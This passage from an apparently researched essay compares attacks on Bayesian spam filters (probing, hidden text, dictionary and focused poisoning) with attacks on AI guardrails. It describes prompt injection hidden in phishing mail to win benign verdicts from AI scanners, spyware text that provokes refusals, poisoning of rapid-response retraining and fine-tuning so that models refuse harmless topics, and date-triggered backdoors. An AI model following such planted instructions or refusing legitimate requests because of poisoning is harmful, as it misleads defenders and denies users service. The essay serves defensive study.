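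Frequent retraining was the only defence that Lowd and Meek found effective. Before retraining, adding words found by probing cut the amount of spam the filters blocked by between 63% and almost 100%. Lowd and Meek then added 5,000 newer messages to the training data, with attack words in the spam, and gave these messages extra weight. After retraining, both filters blocked about as much spam as they had before the attack, whether or not the spam contained the added words.

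Graham-Cumming described this as a recovery even with poisoned training data. But every padded message had the correct label, so the result shows only that a filter can learn a new spammer tactic from correctly labeled examples. The test also reused the same lists of attack words, so it did not measure what would happen if the attacker probed the retrained filter for new words. Lowd and Meek wrote that they "assume (and hope!)" that operators can retrain faster than spammers can find new words.

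### Personal filters and shared filters

Graham (2002) had predicted that guessing which words to add would fail. His original formula used only the 15 tokens whose scores were farthest from 0.5, so neutral words such as "onion" could not displace "viagra", however many were added. A spammer would need words that were unusually common in the recipient's legitimate mail, such as the names of friends or terms from their work, and those differ from person to person. Graham (2003) reported in *So Far, So Good* that spammers had started pasting in passages from books and news articles. These had almost no effect on his filter because they resembled neither spam nor the mail he usually received.

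Personal vocabularies are not entirely secret, however. Graham-Cumming (2004), in *spam classification breaker*, found that about 40% of the uncommon words near his own email address on the internet were what he called "pure ham". A spammer would have to collect such words separately for each recipient, but the programs that harvest addresses from web pages could gather the words at the same time.

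The protection is much weaker when everyone shares one filter. Lowd and Meek trained their filters on mail from many Hotmail users and tested them on mail to different users, so an attacker needed to find only one set of words. They estimated that it would be reasonable to send 100,000 test messages to get 10 million spam messages delivered, but that even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts. Graham himself had urged AOL and Microsoft to start their users on filters trained on everybody's mail, because most people would not bother to train their own.

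A shared filter can still work well if its users have a lot in common. Blosser and Josephsen (2004), in *Scalable Centralized Bayesian Spam Mitigation with Bogofilter*, describe a single set of word counts that served more than 2,000 accounts at VHA, an alliance of American hospitals. They estimated that it blocked 98% to 99% of spam, and in more than a year they heard of only two legitimate business messages that it had blocked. VHA's staff wrote about hospitals and medical supplies, and this shared vocabulary may have provided some of the protection that Graham expected from a personal one.

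Most AI guardrails seem closer to Hotmail's position than to VHA's. If a chat service uses the same guardrail for all its customers, a wording that gets past it for one customer should work for the others until the next update. A guardrail with separate rules for each task, such as Uber's, would give an attacker less to reuse.

### Hidden text

Unrelated words added to a sales pitch make it look suspicious to the recipient, so spammers often hide them. Malayter (2003), in *spam designed to defeat Bayesian filters*, answered questions about a spam message that contained random words in almost white text. SpamBayes's developers had discussed ways to ignore such text but rejected most of them because they did not catch more spam. The filter could usually still identify these messages from their links and headers, though apparently not this one.

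*Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes a later, more inventive attack on Gmail. A spammer noticed that when a message contained several attachments of the same kind, Gmail displayed only the last one. The spammer put a list of reputable web domains in an invisible first attachment, so that the filter would process names the recipient never saw. Bursztein, who worked on Google's defences against abuse, does not say how many of these messages got through. He recommends combining several kinds of detector so that a message has to get past all of them. Gmail used a sender reputation system, two classifiers and other methods he does not disclose.

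Hidden text is now common in malicious email. *Too salty to handle* (2025), by Cisco's security research group Talos, draws on 17 months of monitoring. One message imitating PayPal contained the invisible sentence "Great news, we've got your order". Another, in English, contained hidden French words, and Microsoft's mail filter misidentified its language. This error could help a spammer if the filter uses language to choose its next checks.

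The security company Barracuda found more than a million phishing emails with hidden harmless text, according to the OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026). The attackers used large language models to scale up these campaigns. In 2003 Graham thought that the only promising way around a filter was to rewrite spam in less suspicious language, and that spam software could not do this for the sender because "it would take AI to do that."

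Some hidden text targets AI directly. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes a fake Booking.com invoice, sent in September 2025, with invisible instructions for a language model to classify the message as benign. This is prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into text that an AI system has to process. A filter that only counts words cannot follow instructions, so older spam filters were not vulnerable to this attack. Scholten and Filar (2026) write in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* that almost all the prompt injection their company, Sublime Security, sees in real email is an attempt to get a harmless verdict from security tools.

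Other senders still use irrelevant text. Hackread's *Scammers Use Hidden Text to Bypass AI Email Filters in Phishing Scams* describes a fake health insurance message that contained a story from a fiction website. Researchers thought the sender wanted a language model to mistake the message for a creative newsletter.

There is less evidence that these messages deceive AI-based filters. In IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt injection tricks not for humans but AI*, an interviewee who had seen a few dozen cases in one week said, "We did not see it work". Cisco Talos did show that hidden text could make one part of such a filter fail. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, correctly classified a phishing message as a request for action, but classified it as an attempt to schedule a meeting after the researchers added hidden text. They did not test a complete commercial filter this way.

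The best defence is to remove everything the recipient will not see before the filter examines the message, as Cisco Talos recommends. Blocking every message that contains hidden text would cause false positives, because legitimate senders also hide tracking images and alternative layouts for phones. Similarly, when Microsoft (2026) searched email for invisible characters that might carry instructions to AI systems, its first version also flagged the flag emoji for England, Scotland and Wales, which contain the same characters. The improved search found finance-themed phishing, which rose sharply on 9 February 2026. Those senders were using the characters to get past filters, not to instruct AI systems.

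Hidden text works in email because the filter processes text that the recipient doesn't see. The attack does not carry over directly to an ordinary chat, where the user writes for the AI model and has nobody to hide the text from. It could matter when an AI assistant processes web pages or email on a user's behalf. Sublime Security's *Prompt injection attacks don't look like what you're seeing in social media* describes attacks on assistants that manage mailboxes as mostly demonstrations so far.

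A guardrail can still misjudge a request whose wording disguises its meaning, although Sangfor's final version did fairly well on three disguises it had not seen in training. Like a spammer, an attacker has reason to probe the guardrail to learn which disguises work.

### Limits on what a prober can learn

Graham-Cumming's probing attack depended on remote images, so mail programs could stop it by refusing to load them. In *POPFile vs. POPFile*, Atwood welcomed an update to Microsoft's Outlook Express that blocked images from anyone outside the user's address book. Graham-Cumming also advised operators not to send spammers delivery errors, and thought cutting off all feedback would defeat probing "trivially".

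Cutting off all feedback to spammers was difficult. Cisco Talos has found senders who use an email's formatting code to track what recipients do with the message. A spammer can also open an account with the target's provider, send test messages to it and see which folder they land in. Blosser and Josephsen noticed spammers who monitored whether their mail reached VHA and changed their messages to avoid its earlier filters. Google also knew that spammers regularly tested whether their messages arrived.

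Operators who cannot hide a filter's verdict can still hide the score behind it. In 2007 Taylor and colleagues explained why Google did not sort Gmail users' spam folders by score. Sorting would have helped people find legitimate messages that the filter had blocked, and their corrections would have supplied labels that Google badly needed. But it would also have shown spammers whether a change to a message had lowered its score, even if the filter still blocked the message. For the same reason, Google did not add scores to the headers of messages that users downloaded to other mail programs.

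Hiding the score slows probing but does not stop it. Lowd and Meek's method needed only the verdict, because it first found a message so close to the threshold that one word could change the outcome. They also considered a filter that gives inconsistent answers on purpose. If it makes mistakes at random, the attacker can repeat each test and take the average. If it makes more mistakes near the threshold, the attacker can use the inconsistency to find the threshold. In both cases, the extra errors also affect honest users.

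Bursztein advises operators to delay feedback as long as possible, leave out detailed error codes and limit how many tests an attacker can run. Limits usually apply to each account or internet address. If a service allowed each account 100 test messages a day, one account would need 31 days to send the 3,083 messages that Lowd and Meek's quicker search used against the naive Bayes filter. Someone with 31 accounts could finish in a day, because the tests can run in parallel. The slower search would need 620 accounts to finish in a day.

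Rate limits therefore create demand for accounts. Bursztein considers them a major reason for the active black market in accounts and internet addresses. Google had already seen spammers create thousands of accounts with software and get people to solve the puzzles meant to block it. A limit still helps if it makes probing cost more than the attacker expects to gain.

### What a chat service can copy

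Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) found in *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack* that repeated queries can reveal how a commercial guardrail decides. A chat service has fewer ways to prevent this than an email provider. A mail filter can move a message to the spam folder without telling the sender, but a chat user is waiting for an answer and sees a refusal at once. Email providers can also block remote images, which can tell a sender that a message was opened. A chat service has no equivalent defense, and it can't delay every verdict without delaying every answer.

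The service could instead wait some time after suspicious requests before suspending an account, which would make it harder for account owners to work out which request led to the suspension. But they could keep probing in the meantime, so this would be a poor choice where a single successful request could cause serious harm.

The practice of giving minimal feedback is easier to copy. A service can leave scores and categories of harm out of its refusals and use the same wording whether the guardrail or the main model refused. The category and justification that Sangfor's guardrail adds to each verdict would be safer in internal logs than in a message to the user. The drawback is that people with legitimate requests cannot tell whether rephrasing would help. Google accepted a similar drawback when it made mistakes in the spam folder harder to find.

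Rate limits probably carry over best to AI guardrails, especially if the service counts refusals as well as requests. If a guardrail flagged live traffic as rarely as Anthropic's newer one did, a typical user would trigger it about once in 2,000 conversations. Someone probing for its threshold would trigger it far more often, because many of their test requests would cross it. Yao and colleagues likewise assume that a provider can audit queries and refuse clients it identifies as attackers.

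A limit on refusals per account could block thousands of people because of one person's behaviour, since a business customer may send all its users' requests through one account. To limit users individually, the provider would need the business to supply a separate identifier for each one, and to do so honestly. An attacker could also spread the tests over many purchased accounts, as spammers do. No limit applies to a guardrail that anyone can download, such as Llama Guard, because an attacker can test it privately. An operator who uses such a guardrail unchanged gives up most control over probing.

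If a service independently checked the request, the answer and the account's recent behaviour, but gave the same refusal whichever check failed, the user would not know what to change. Each check would need a low false positive rate, because a legitimate request would have to pass all of them.

Frequent retraining could also shorten the time that any wording a prober finds keeps working, as it did in Lowd and Meek's experiment, but they retrained on correctly labeled data. A guardrail that learns online may collect the prober's test requests as training data. If it labels them with its own verdicts, every request that got through becomes an example of acceptable use.

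## Poisoning that makes a filter block legitimate messages

Spam padded with ordinary words can do harm even when the filter catches it. The filter or the user correctly labels the message as spam, and after the next round of training the filter treats every word in it as slightly more typical of spam, including the words the sender copied from legitimate mail. If enough of these messages enter the training set, the filter starts to block legitimate messages. Graham-Cumming called this a type II attack, as opposed to a type I attack, in which the sender tries to get spam delivered.

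The attacker does not have to corrupt any labels. A conscientious user who reports every piece of spam helps the attack along.

### How far a word's score can move

In the earlier example of SpamBayes's arithmetic, a word appeared in 2 of 5,000 spam messages and 20 of 5,000 ham messages, so its raw score was 0.09. Suppose an attacker sends 100 spam messages that contain the word, and the filter trains on all of them. The word is now in 102 of 5,100 spam messages, or 2%, and still in 0.4% of ham. Its raw score rises to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.004), or 0.83, which makes it fairly strong evidence of spam instead of ham.

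The score of a more common word changes much less. A word that appears in 50 spam and 500 ham messages also starts at 0.09, because the ratio is the same. After the same 100 attack messages, it appears in 2.9% of spam and 10% of ham, and its score is only 0.23. The last column below gives the number of attack messages needed to bring each word's score to 0.5, where the word is evidence for neither spam nor ham.

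| Word's history in training | Raw score before | Raw score after 100 attack messages | Attack messages needed to reach 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 spam, 1 ham | 0 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 2 spam, 20 ham | 0.09 | 0.83 | 18 |
| 50 spam, 500 ham | 0.09 | 0.23 | 500 |

The effect on whole messages is just as uneven. If three words like the one in the middle row are the only usable tokens in a legitimate message, its score rises from 0.02 to 0.94, above the spam cut-off. With three of the more common words, the message would score 0.11 and still reach the inbox.

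Rare words, such as the names of colleagues, products and projects, are also some of the best evidence a filter has that a message is legitimate, because each appears in only a few messages and hardly ever in spam. Graham expected them to defeat evasion because a spammer could not guess them. A poisoner can send so many words that there is no need to guess.

### The dictionary attack

Nelson and colleagues worked out what an attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail should send. Adding a word to an attack message does not change the score of any other word, and raising a word's score never lowers the score of a message that contains it. An extra word therefore never weakens the attack, so the best attack message contains every possible word.

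In practice the attacker has to settle for a long list of words. Nelson and colleagues tried an English dictionary of 98,568 words and the 90,000 most frequent words in posts to Usenet, an old network of discussion groups. The lists shared about 61,000 words, but the Usenet list also had slang and common misspellings.

They took their test mail from the TREC 2005 collection, which is based on real messages from the energy company Enron. They trained SpamBayes on 10,000 messages, half of them spam. Then they added attack messages that had empty headers and were labeled as spam, retrained the filter, and tested it on legitimate messages that were not in the training data. They did this ten times, holding back a different tenth of the mail for testing each time.

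With 101 attack messages, about 1% of the training set, the Usenet list caused the filter to misclassify 36% of ham. The dictionary did less damage, while a simulated attack with every possible word soon made the filter label all ham as spam. Nelson and colleagues judged that with 1% of the training set poisoned, most users would no longer benefit from the filter.

The 1% figure understates the size of the attack because the attack messages were enormous. Nelson and colleagues point out that at 2% of messages, the Usenet attack contained about 6.4 times as many tokens as all the original mail, which works out to roughly 300 times as many tokens per message. They argue that an operator is more likely to notice the number of messages than the number of tokens. That is probably true of someone glancing at a mailbox, but a program could easily check message length.

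Mason (2008), in *interesting paper*, a post to the SpamBayes mailing list, suggested limiting how many tokens the filter learns from each message. The arithmetic supports this idea. With a limit of 300 tokens, an attacker would need 300 messages to send the whole Usenet list once, and 30,000 to send it 100 times. These messages would also increase the spam total by which the filter divides its counts. The rare word from the example would reach only 0.42, and the more common one would fall to 0.04, making it stronger evidence of ham than before. Mason did not test the limit, and an attacker could respond with a shorter list of better-chosen words.

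Stern, Mason and Shepherd (2004) used such a short list in an earlier experiment, described in *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers*. Their list held the 1,000 most common English words, which made up 43% of all the words in their test mail. They added 2 of these words to the subject line and 100 to the body of every spam message, in both training and testing. The mail came from a public collection of 2,412 legitimate and 481 spam messages, and the filter was a simple naive Bayes program.

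Precision, the share of blocked messages that really were spam, fell from 84.7% to 67.1%. In a version of the filter that ignored uninformative words, it fell from 94.5% to 84.5%. These percentages imply that the number of blocked legitimate messages rose from about 87 to 235 in the first version and from about 28 to 88 in the second. False positives roughly tripled in both, but the attacker had to pad all the spam, which was 17% of the collection. The scores of common words change slowly, as the table shows, which would explain why this attack needed a much larger share of the mail than the one with 90,000 words.

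Stern and colleagues proposed two countermeasures. A filter could ignore the most common words, though some messages would then have almost no usable text. It could instead pull a word's score towards 0.5 if a stranger could easily guess that the recipient uses it, so that the filter relies only on words that are hard to guess. The second idea is better, but it assumes that the attacker doesn't know the recipient.

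Other filters besides SpamBayes were also at risk. *Availability Attack Case Study* (2019) notes that Bogofilter, the Thunderbird mail program and the learned part of SpamAssassin use essentially the same algorithm. The damage to each would depend on how much the learned score counts in the final verdict.

### Blocking one expected message

An attacker who knows something about a particular message doesn't need the dictionary. The attacker can send spam containing words that the message is likely to include, which Nelson and colleagues call a focused attack. In their example, a contractor tries to keep rival bids from reaching a customer by filling spam with the names of the competing companies, their products and their employees.

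They tested this on a training set of 5,000 messages, half of them spam, with 20 randomly chosen legitimate messages as targets. The simulated attacker guessed each word of the target with a fixed probability and sent 300 attack messages. When the attacker knew 30% of the words, the filter changed its classification of the target in 60% of cases. With half the words and only 100 attack messages, it misclassified the target 32% of the time. (The paper describes the 300 messages as 16% of the original training set, but they are 6%.)

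An attacker needs to guess only some of the words in a legitimate message, because the attack raises the spam scores of the guessed words far more than it lowers the scores of the rest. The missed words' scores fall slightly because the total amount of spam grows. In the worked example, 100 attack messages that leave out the rare word lower its score only from 0.091 to 0.089.

An attacker hardly needs to guess the wording of messages that come from a template. In *Reverse Bayesian poisoning*, Jonker, Mauw and Schmitz targeted the emails of Helios, an online voting system that the International Association for Cryptologic Research has used to elect its board. Helios emails each voter a link, an ID and a password. A voter who never sees that email cannot vote, and Helios does not follow up with people who don't vote.

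Jonker and colleagues wrote 50 attack messages, each 115 words long, that alternated words from the Helios templates with typical spam words. They trained Bogofilter on mail from the Enron collection, fed it the attack messages one at a time, and after each one checked how it scored 12 genuine Helios emails from four invented elections. In the test they plotted, with 11,000 training messages, the scores for all four elections rose sharply after a few attack messages. Bogofilter classifies a message as spam when its score reaches 99%. Even when the researchers trained it on the full collection, fewer than 50 attack messages sometimes pushed a genuine election email past that threshold.

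Fifty messages would be less than half a percent of an 11,000-message training set. The attack probably needed so few because words such as "Helios" and "voter" were rare in an energy company's mail, so the filter had few legitimate messages containing them to offset the spam. An organisation that regularly used Helios would have more genuine Helios emails in its training set, and its filter should be harder to poison.

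The experiment assumed that the victim would mark every attack message as spam, though Bogofilter could do this itself with its self-training option turned on. Jonker and colleagues ran Bogofilter directly on stored messages, without a mail system, and describe their attack messages as crude. An attacker could open accounts with a large provider, send the attack messages to them and report them as spam. The provider's shared filter might then block real election mail for all users. Jonker and colleagues did not try the attack on Gmail because they feared their test would cause this.

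Simple measures can protect a message that people expect. The recipient can add the sender's address to a list whose mail always gets through. Election officials can text voters that the passwords have gone out, so that they know to look for them. Both measures depend on somebody knowing in advance which message matters.

### Who gains from false positives

An ordinary bulk spammer gains little from this kind of poisoning and may even lose by it. In the 2004 experiment, the poisoned filter caught all the spam, up from 99.6% before. Stern and colleagues compared the spammers' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by not cooperating. The attack would need all the biggest senders to pad their mail with common words, but any one of them could leave the poisoning to the others and send unpadded spam, which would be more likely to get through. Filters that had already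 learned from a lot of clean mail would also change slowly, though a newly installed one would be easier to mislead.

A spammer might still benefit if the victim gave up on the filter. Nelson and colleagues see this as the purpose of the dictionary attack, because a user who keeps losing legitimate mail will switch the filter off or search the spam folder, and will see more spam either way. But spammers who took no part in the attack would benefit too, so any one spammer has only a weak incentive to carry it out.

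The record of real attacks fits this reasoning. A SpamAssassin (2004) presentation singled out poisoning with conversational English as an attack that "does work". When Nelson and colleagues published their paper in 2008, Mason, who created SpamAssassin and helped write the 2004 study, called their attack very similar to his own. He said he had not seen spammers use such attacks in the intervening four years. Graham-Cumming concluded in 2006 that poisoning was real but "either impractical or defeatable".

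Mason was well placed to notice a large campaign, so his remark is good evidence that dictionary attacks were rare or absent up to 2008. It is much weaker evidence about focused attacks. A filter developer would not notice fifty odd-looking spam messages sent to one office, and the victims would have no reason to keep them. Jonker and colleagues make the same point about voters, who might delete the attack messages long before the election.

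People other than spammers have the best reasons to cause false positives. A company bidding for a contract gains if the filter blocks a rival's offer. Someone who wants to influence an election gains if voters at one institution never receive their voting passwords, and a filter shared across that institution would be a convenient target. A government or pressure group could block a newsletter in the same way. All of them want to block a few particular messages while the filter handles everything else normally, because someone will soon investigate a filter that blocks everything.

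Attackers have similar motives for poisoning AI guardrails. *Rapid Poison* gives the example of a guardrail that blocks any request mentioning a certain company, which benefits its competitors. It also describes how an operator whose guardrail blocks too many harmless requests may raise the threshold for blocking and so let more jailbreaks through, much as a user might switch off a spam filter. This is a realistic concern, since false positives limited how widely Anthropic could use its earlier classifiers.

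### Making AI refuse by changing the input

Several recent studies show that attackers can make AI safeguards refuse harmless requests. Many of these attacks add something to the safeguard's input without changing the safeguard itself. Like the dictionary attack, they cause false positives, but these false positives stop as soon as somebody removes the added material.

In *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024) added short, apparently meaningless text to other people's requests. About 30 characters were enough to make Llama Guard 3 block more than 97% of harmless requests. That attack required access to the guardrail's internal workings, which anyone can get by downloading it. Without such access, the attack still succeeded about 85% of the time when the text came at the start or end of the request. GPT-4o, a chat model from OpenAI, refused no more than 16% of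 requests.

The attacker in this study must first get the text into the victim's requests, for instance by tampering with a template that the victim's software adds to each one. Someone with that access could often do more serious harm. The two defences that Zhang and colleagues tried reduced the attack's success but left the guardrail catching fewer than 30% of harmful requests. Inspecting the template and deleting the attacker's text would work better.

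*The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) describes how small changes to harmless pictures can also set off false alarms in guardrails that check images. An attacker could post such pictures on social media or add them to public datasets, and other people would then pass them on to AI systems without knowing they had been altered.

Malware authors already try to provoke refusals from AI tools. Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) describes spyware with forbidden text at the top of the file, apparently so that an AI tool will refuse to analyse the rest. It adds that conventional checks, such as searching for known patterns in the code, still work. WeLiveSecurity, a news site run by the security company ESET, reports a similar case called GuardBreaker. Fetterman (2026) calls such techniques "AI-analysis evasion" in *Ignore all instructions and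 read this blog*.

In these cases, malware may evade examination by making the AI tool refuse an analyst's legitimate request. WeLiveSecurity recommends that a missing answer should trigger further checks, and that no language model should decide alone whether code is safe. A mail system that delivered every message its filter failed to process would have the same weakness.

### Making AI refuse by changing the training

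Attacks on training last longer because the fault is in the model, so removing text from a request can't fix it. Two of the studies tested the main AI model rather than a separate guardrail. Zhang and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which lets customers train a model further on their own examples. After training on 10 poisoned examples, GPT-3.5 refused 57% of harmless requests. With 20 examples, it refused 78% of harmless requests that contained a trigger phrase. The newer GPT-4o refused only 2% and 13% in the same two tests.

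Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025), in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, tried to make models refuse requests only on chosen subjects. When they poisoned 12% of 10,000 training examples, four freely available models refused, on average, between 88% and 91% of harmless requests about the chosen topics or groups, which included lawyers and the US Democratic Party. The models refused only about 2% of requests on other subjects. With 2% of the examples poisoned, one model still refused 68% of harmless requests about the chosen subjects.

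The consequences could be serious for people who never learn why they got no answer. In one demonstration with 1% of the training data poisoned, a medical chatbot refused health questions from patients of one ethnic group, and its answer rates for different groups differed by 23 percentage points. In another, a system for screening job applications rejected graduates of one university. But the attacker in these demonstrations supplies part of the training set directly or publishes a tainted add-on for others to download, while a user of a chat service normally has much less control over training.

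The attack in *Rapid Poison* is the closest to the email attacks, because it poisons a separate guardrail through the requests that guardrail learns from. It targets rapid response, the loop that retrains a guardrail on machine-written variants of captured jailbreaks. According to *Rapid Poison*, Anthropic has adopted rapid response in the safeguards for some of its models. The study used Llama Guard 4 as the guardrail and Google's Gemini models to write the variants. The training set had 3,000 variants labelled unsafe and 3,000 harmless requests from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations.

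The attacker supplied 18 of the 900 captured jailbreaks, enough to poison at most about 1% of the training set. Hidden instructions in those 18 made the writing model produce harmless questions instead of variants, and those questions entered the training set as unsafe examples. The retrained guardrail then blocked 98% of harmless questions about professional law in one test and every multiple-choice question in another. Without poisoning, the false positive rates in both tests were close to zero. When the attack targeted the name ChatGPT, the guardrail blocked 98% of harmless requests that mentioned ChatGPT and 19% of those that mentioned its rival Claude.

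An operator could easily miss an attack this narrow. If one conversation in 10,000 mentions a certain company and the guardrail blocks 98% of those, its overall false positive rate rises by only about 0.01 percentage points. A chat user does see the refusal, though, and may complain, unlike a voter whose password goes to the spam folder unnoticed.

These results depended on wrong labels. The questions about law were harmless, but the loop labeled them unsafe because it treated everything the writing model produced as a jailbreak. The labels in the dictionary attack were all correct. *Rapid Poison* includes a test closer to that attack, where the attacker used no hidden instructions and only worked the target name into real jailbreaks. With 1% poisoning, the guardrail blocked 6% to 9.5% of harmless requests that mentioned the name.

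That is far below 98%, though still a noticeable nuisance for the company concerned. It suggests that correctly labelled examples can mislead a language model, but less easily than they mislead a filter that counts words. The comparison is loose because the email experiments used different data and much longer attack messages.

Protecting the writing model also helped. When the researchers replaced it with Meta SecAlign, which is trained to ignore instructions hidden in its input, the false positive rate on law questions dropped from 98% to 0%. But they had fixed their hidden instructions in advance, and they expect an attacker who adapted to the new model to do better. No one has reported seeing this attack outside the experiments.

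### Harmful examples about a legitimate topic

Correctly labelled examples can mislead a guardrail if they are one-sided. Suppose its training data contains hundreds of harmful requests about a certain medicine and no harmless ones. The guardrail could learn to recognise harmful intent, but it could do equally well in training by blocking every mention of the medicine. If it learned to do that, it would also block questions from patients and nurses about the right dose.

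By analogy with the word scores, the danger should be greatest for topics that are rare in the harmless training data. A guardrail has probably been trained on thousands of harmless requests about cooking, so a hundred harmful ones would hardly change how it classifies the topic. But its training data may include no harmless requests about an unusual medicine or a small company. An attacker could exploit this by sending many harmful requests that mention the target and relying on the operator to label them correctly. Ordinary misuse could unintentionally have the same effect.

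A large general collection of harmless requests offers limited protection because it may contain few or no requests about the target. The 3,000 WildChat requests in *Rapid Poison* did not prevent the attacks, even when the poisoned examples also came from WildChat.

SESG, Sangfor's update loop, addresses the problem more directly by pairing harmful examples with harmless ones on the same topic. For gambling, the harmless examples include requests for material that discourages it. The topic then appears equally often under both labels, so it predicts neither and would score 0.5 under the SpamBayes formula.

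SESG balances style in the same way for jailbreak techniques such as writing in classical Chinese. Of the harmless requests in that style, 20% to 30% must be difficult cases that resemble harmful ones.

After training, the false positive rate on Sangfor's gambling test fell from 17.8% to 1.5%, and the guardrail caught 99% of the harmful requests. On the role-play test, false positives fell from 66.9% to 1.7%. Ming and colleagues did not compare this training with training on unrelated harmless examples, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the pairing.

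Pairing should also weaken an attempt to poison a topic, although this is an inference, since nobody attacked SESG in these tests. If someone flooded Sangfor's customers with harmful requests about a competitor's product, and the blue team accepted them as a new category, SESG would generate about 2,000 harmless examples on the same subject. The guardrail would then have more examples of legitimate questions about that product than it had before the attack.

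The protection covers only the features that somebody thinks to balance. SESG builds its harmless examples from the blue team's description of the threat. That description would mention gambling or role-play, but it might omit that most of the captured requests also named the same bank or were multiple-choice questions. The writing models might copy such a detail into both halves of the batch, which would do no harm. But if it appeared only in the harmful half, the guardrail could learn to block requests that contain it, and a test set with the same imbalance would not reveal the mistake.

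## Poisoning that makes a filter let abuse through

Poisoning can also make a filter deliver more spam. The most direct way is to get spam labeled as ham into the training set. A self-training filter does this without an attacker's help whenever it misses a spam message, because it uses its own verdicts as training labels.

### How one miss leads to the next

Suppose a spam campaign advertises a product whose name has never appeared in the training mail. Under the SpamBayes formula, with the settings Robinson suggested, the name starts with a neutral score of 0.5. If the filter passes the first copy and trains on it as ham, the score falls to 0.25. After three copies it is 0.13, and after ten it is 0.05, which is strong evidence of ham. The spammer can then use more suspicious wording, and the product name will help get those messages delivered.

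One correction does not undo this. If a user reports one of the ten copies and the filter relearns it as spam, the score rises only to 0.14, assuming equal amounts of spam and ham in training. The user would have to report five of the ten to return the score to 0.5.

With self-training, spam that evades the filter therefore also poisons it, whether or not the spammer intends it to. SpamAssassin reduced the risk by training only on clear cases, but well-disguised spam can look like a clear case of ham.

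### Diluting the evidence against spam

Graham-Cumming's 2006 experiment on a self-training filter needed no wrong labels. He trained a simple naive Bayes filter on a public mail collection, then ran 10,075 of his own messages through it, including 3,417 spam messages. The filter caught 99.80% of the spam and blocked 0.06% of the legitimate mail.

He then added spam messages, each with one random eight-letter word as its body. Their headers came from a real spam message, so the filter always caught them and trained on them as spam. They diluted the evidence from other spam, because a word's spam score depends on the share of all training spam that contains it, and that share shrinks when the filter learns a lot of spam without the word.

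The SpamBayes formula shows why this takes so many messages. A word that appears in 500 of 5,000 spam messages and 5 of 5,000 ham messages has a raw score of 0.99. If the filter learns another 50,000 spam messages that don't contain the word, the score only falls to 0.90. It takes about 500,000 such messages to bring it down to 0.50.

In his largest test, Graham-Cumming added 100 one-word messages for every real spam message, or 341,700 in all. Detection fell from 99.80% to just under 97%. By his count, the attack got 101 spam messages delivered and used about 3,400 extra messages for each one. The attack also made the filter slightly better at recognising legitimate mail. He judged it impractical, though he thought it would need fewer messages against filters that divide by the total number of words, because one message could then contain many random words.

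He named two easy remedies. One is to delete rarely seen words from the filter's records. That should work in a filter that divides by the number of words, but SpamBayes divides by the number of messages, so it would also have to subtract the attack messages from its total. The other is to avoid training on every message. A filter that trains only on its mistakes would never learn the one-word messages, because it catches them all. Better labels alone would not help, since a person who checked every message would also have labelled the one-word messages as spam.

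### Repeated words in POPFile

POPFile had a different weakness because it counted every repetition of a word, whereas SpamBayes counts each word once per message. In *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack*, Guillion and Graham-Cumming (2006) took a real spam message that one of their own filters had caught and added the word "one" to it 1,000 times. The filter had recorded "one" as almost neutral, at 0.536 for ham and 0.464 for spam.

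Each repetition multiplied the odds of ham by about 1.15. The original message had odds of roughly 5,800 to 1 in favour of spam, so 61 repetitions would have made the odds even. With 1,000 repetitions, POPFile classified the message as ham with near certainty. Guillion and Graham-Cumming used the word records of several long-time users to estimate that a spammer who picked one common English word would succeed between 50% and 80% of the time. They describe no spammer who had tried it.

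This evasion becomes poisoning when the user corrects the mistake, because POPFile then adds 1,000 to the word's spam count. The two researchers demonstrated this with three spam messages that repeated "thanks", "next" and "end", words they had chosen to match an ordinary legitimate email. After they corrected all three messages, POPFile blocked that email. A self-training filter that counted words the same way would instead add the 1,000 repetitions to the ham count and let the next such message through even more easily.

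Guillion and Graham-Cumming suggest capping how often a word can count in one message, ignoring more common words, and ignoring words with scores close to 0.5. The cap seems the best of these defences because it limits both the evasion and the damage from the correction.

### Labels from a separate engine

A model no longer reinforces its own mistakes if a separate system supplies the labels. The security company Kaspersky used this arrangement for DeepQuarantine, a neural network that holds suspicious emails until the company has updated its spam rules and can rescan the emails. The network's inputs are the order of an email's technical headers, its message ID and the name of the program that sent it. The labels come from Kaspersky's main anti-spam engine, which also examines the body of the message.

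Securelist's *How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?* describes how Kaspersky's researchers poisoned this model themselves. Their imagined attacker wanted to cause false positives so that a rival company's legitimate mail would be quarantined. The attacker would send obvious spam with headers that imitated the rival's. The engine would correctly label these messages as spam because of their content, but the network would receive only the headers and learn to associate the rival's headers with spam. The researchers added the poisoned examples directly to the training data, so they did not test the sending and labelling steps.

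For the attack to work, poisoned emails had to make up more than 5% of the training data. With 100 million training emails, that would be over 5 million messages, which Kaspersky thought its monitoring would probably detect. A second version included a date in the message ID and needed only 0.1%, or 100,000 messages. The model then quarantined the rival's mail on that date. A feature that changes a model's verdict in this way is called a hidden trigger or backdoor. When the researchers set the date a year ahead, the poisoning did not show up in the tests they ran before release.

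The same weakness could presumably let spam through. An attacker could send harmless messages with the headers of a planned spam campaign, and the engine would correctly label them as ham. Kaspersky did not test this, and the benefit to a spammer would be limited because the main engine still scans mail that DeepQuarantine does not hold back. Securelist mentions a real attack with the same aim, but it used false reports, with spammers marking large amounts of spam as "not spam" in Google's mail service.

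A guardrail could have a similar gap if it judges requests but gets its labels from a check on the main model's answers. When the main model refuses a harmful request, its answer is harmless. A poorly designed training loop could record that request as safe, even though the main model and the check both worked correctly. This is an inference from the email case. GuardrailAgent would not make this mistake, because it adds only requests whose answers its second check has flagged.

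### Spam that nobody reports

Ordinary users can also mislead a filter by not reporting spam. Google warned in 2007 that if a provider counts unreported mail as legitimate and fewer than half the recipients report a new spam campaign, most copies may enter training as ham.

The SpamBayes formula shows why half is the turning point. If a word appears only in this campaign, a share *r* of recipients report it, and the training set contains equal amounts of spam and ham, the word's raw score is

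*p* = *r* / (*r* + (1 − *r*)) = *r*

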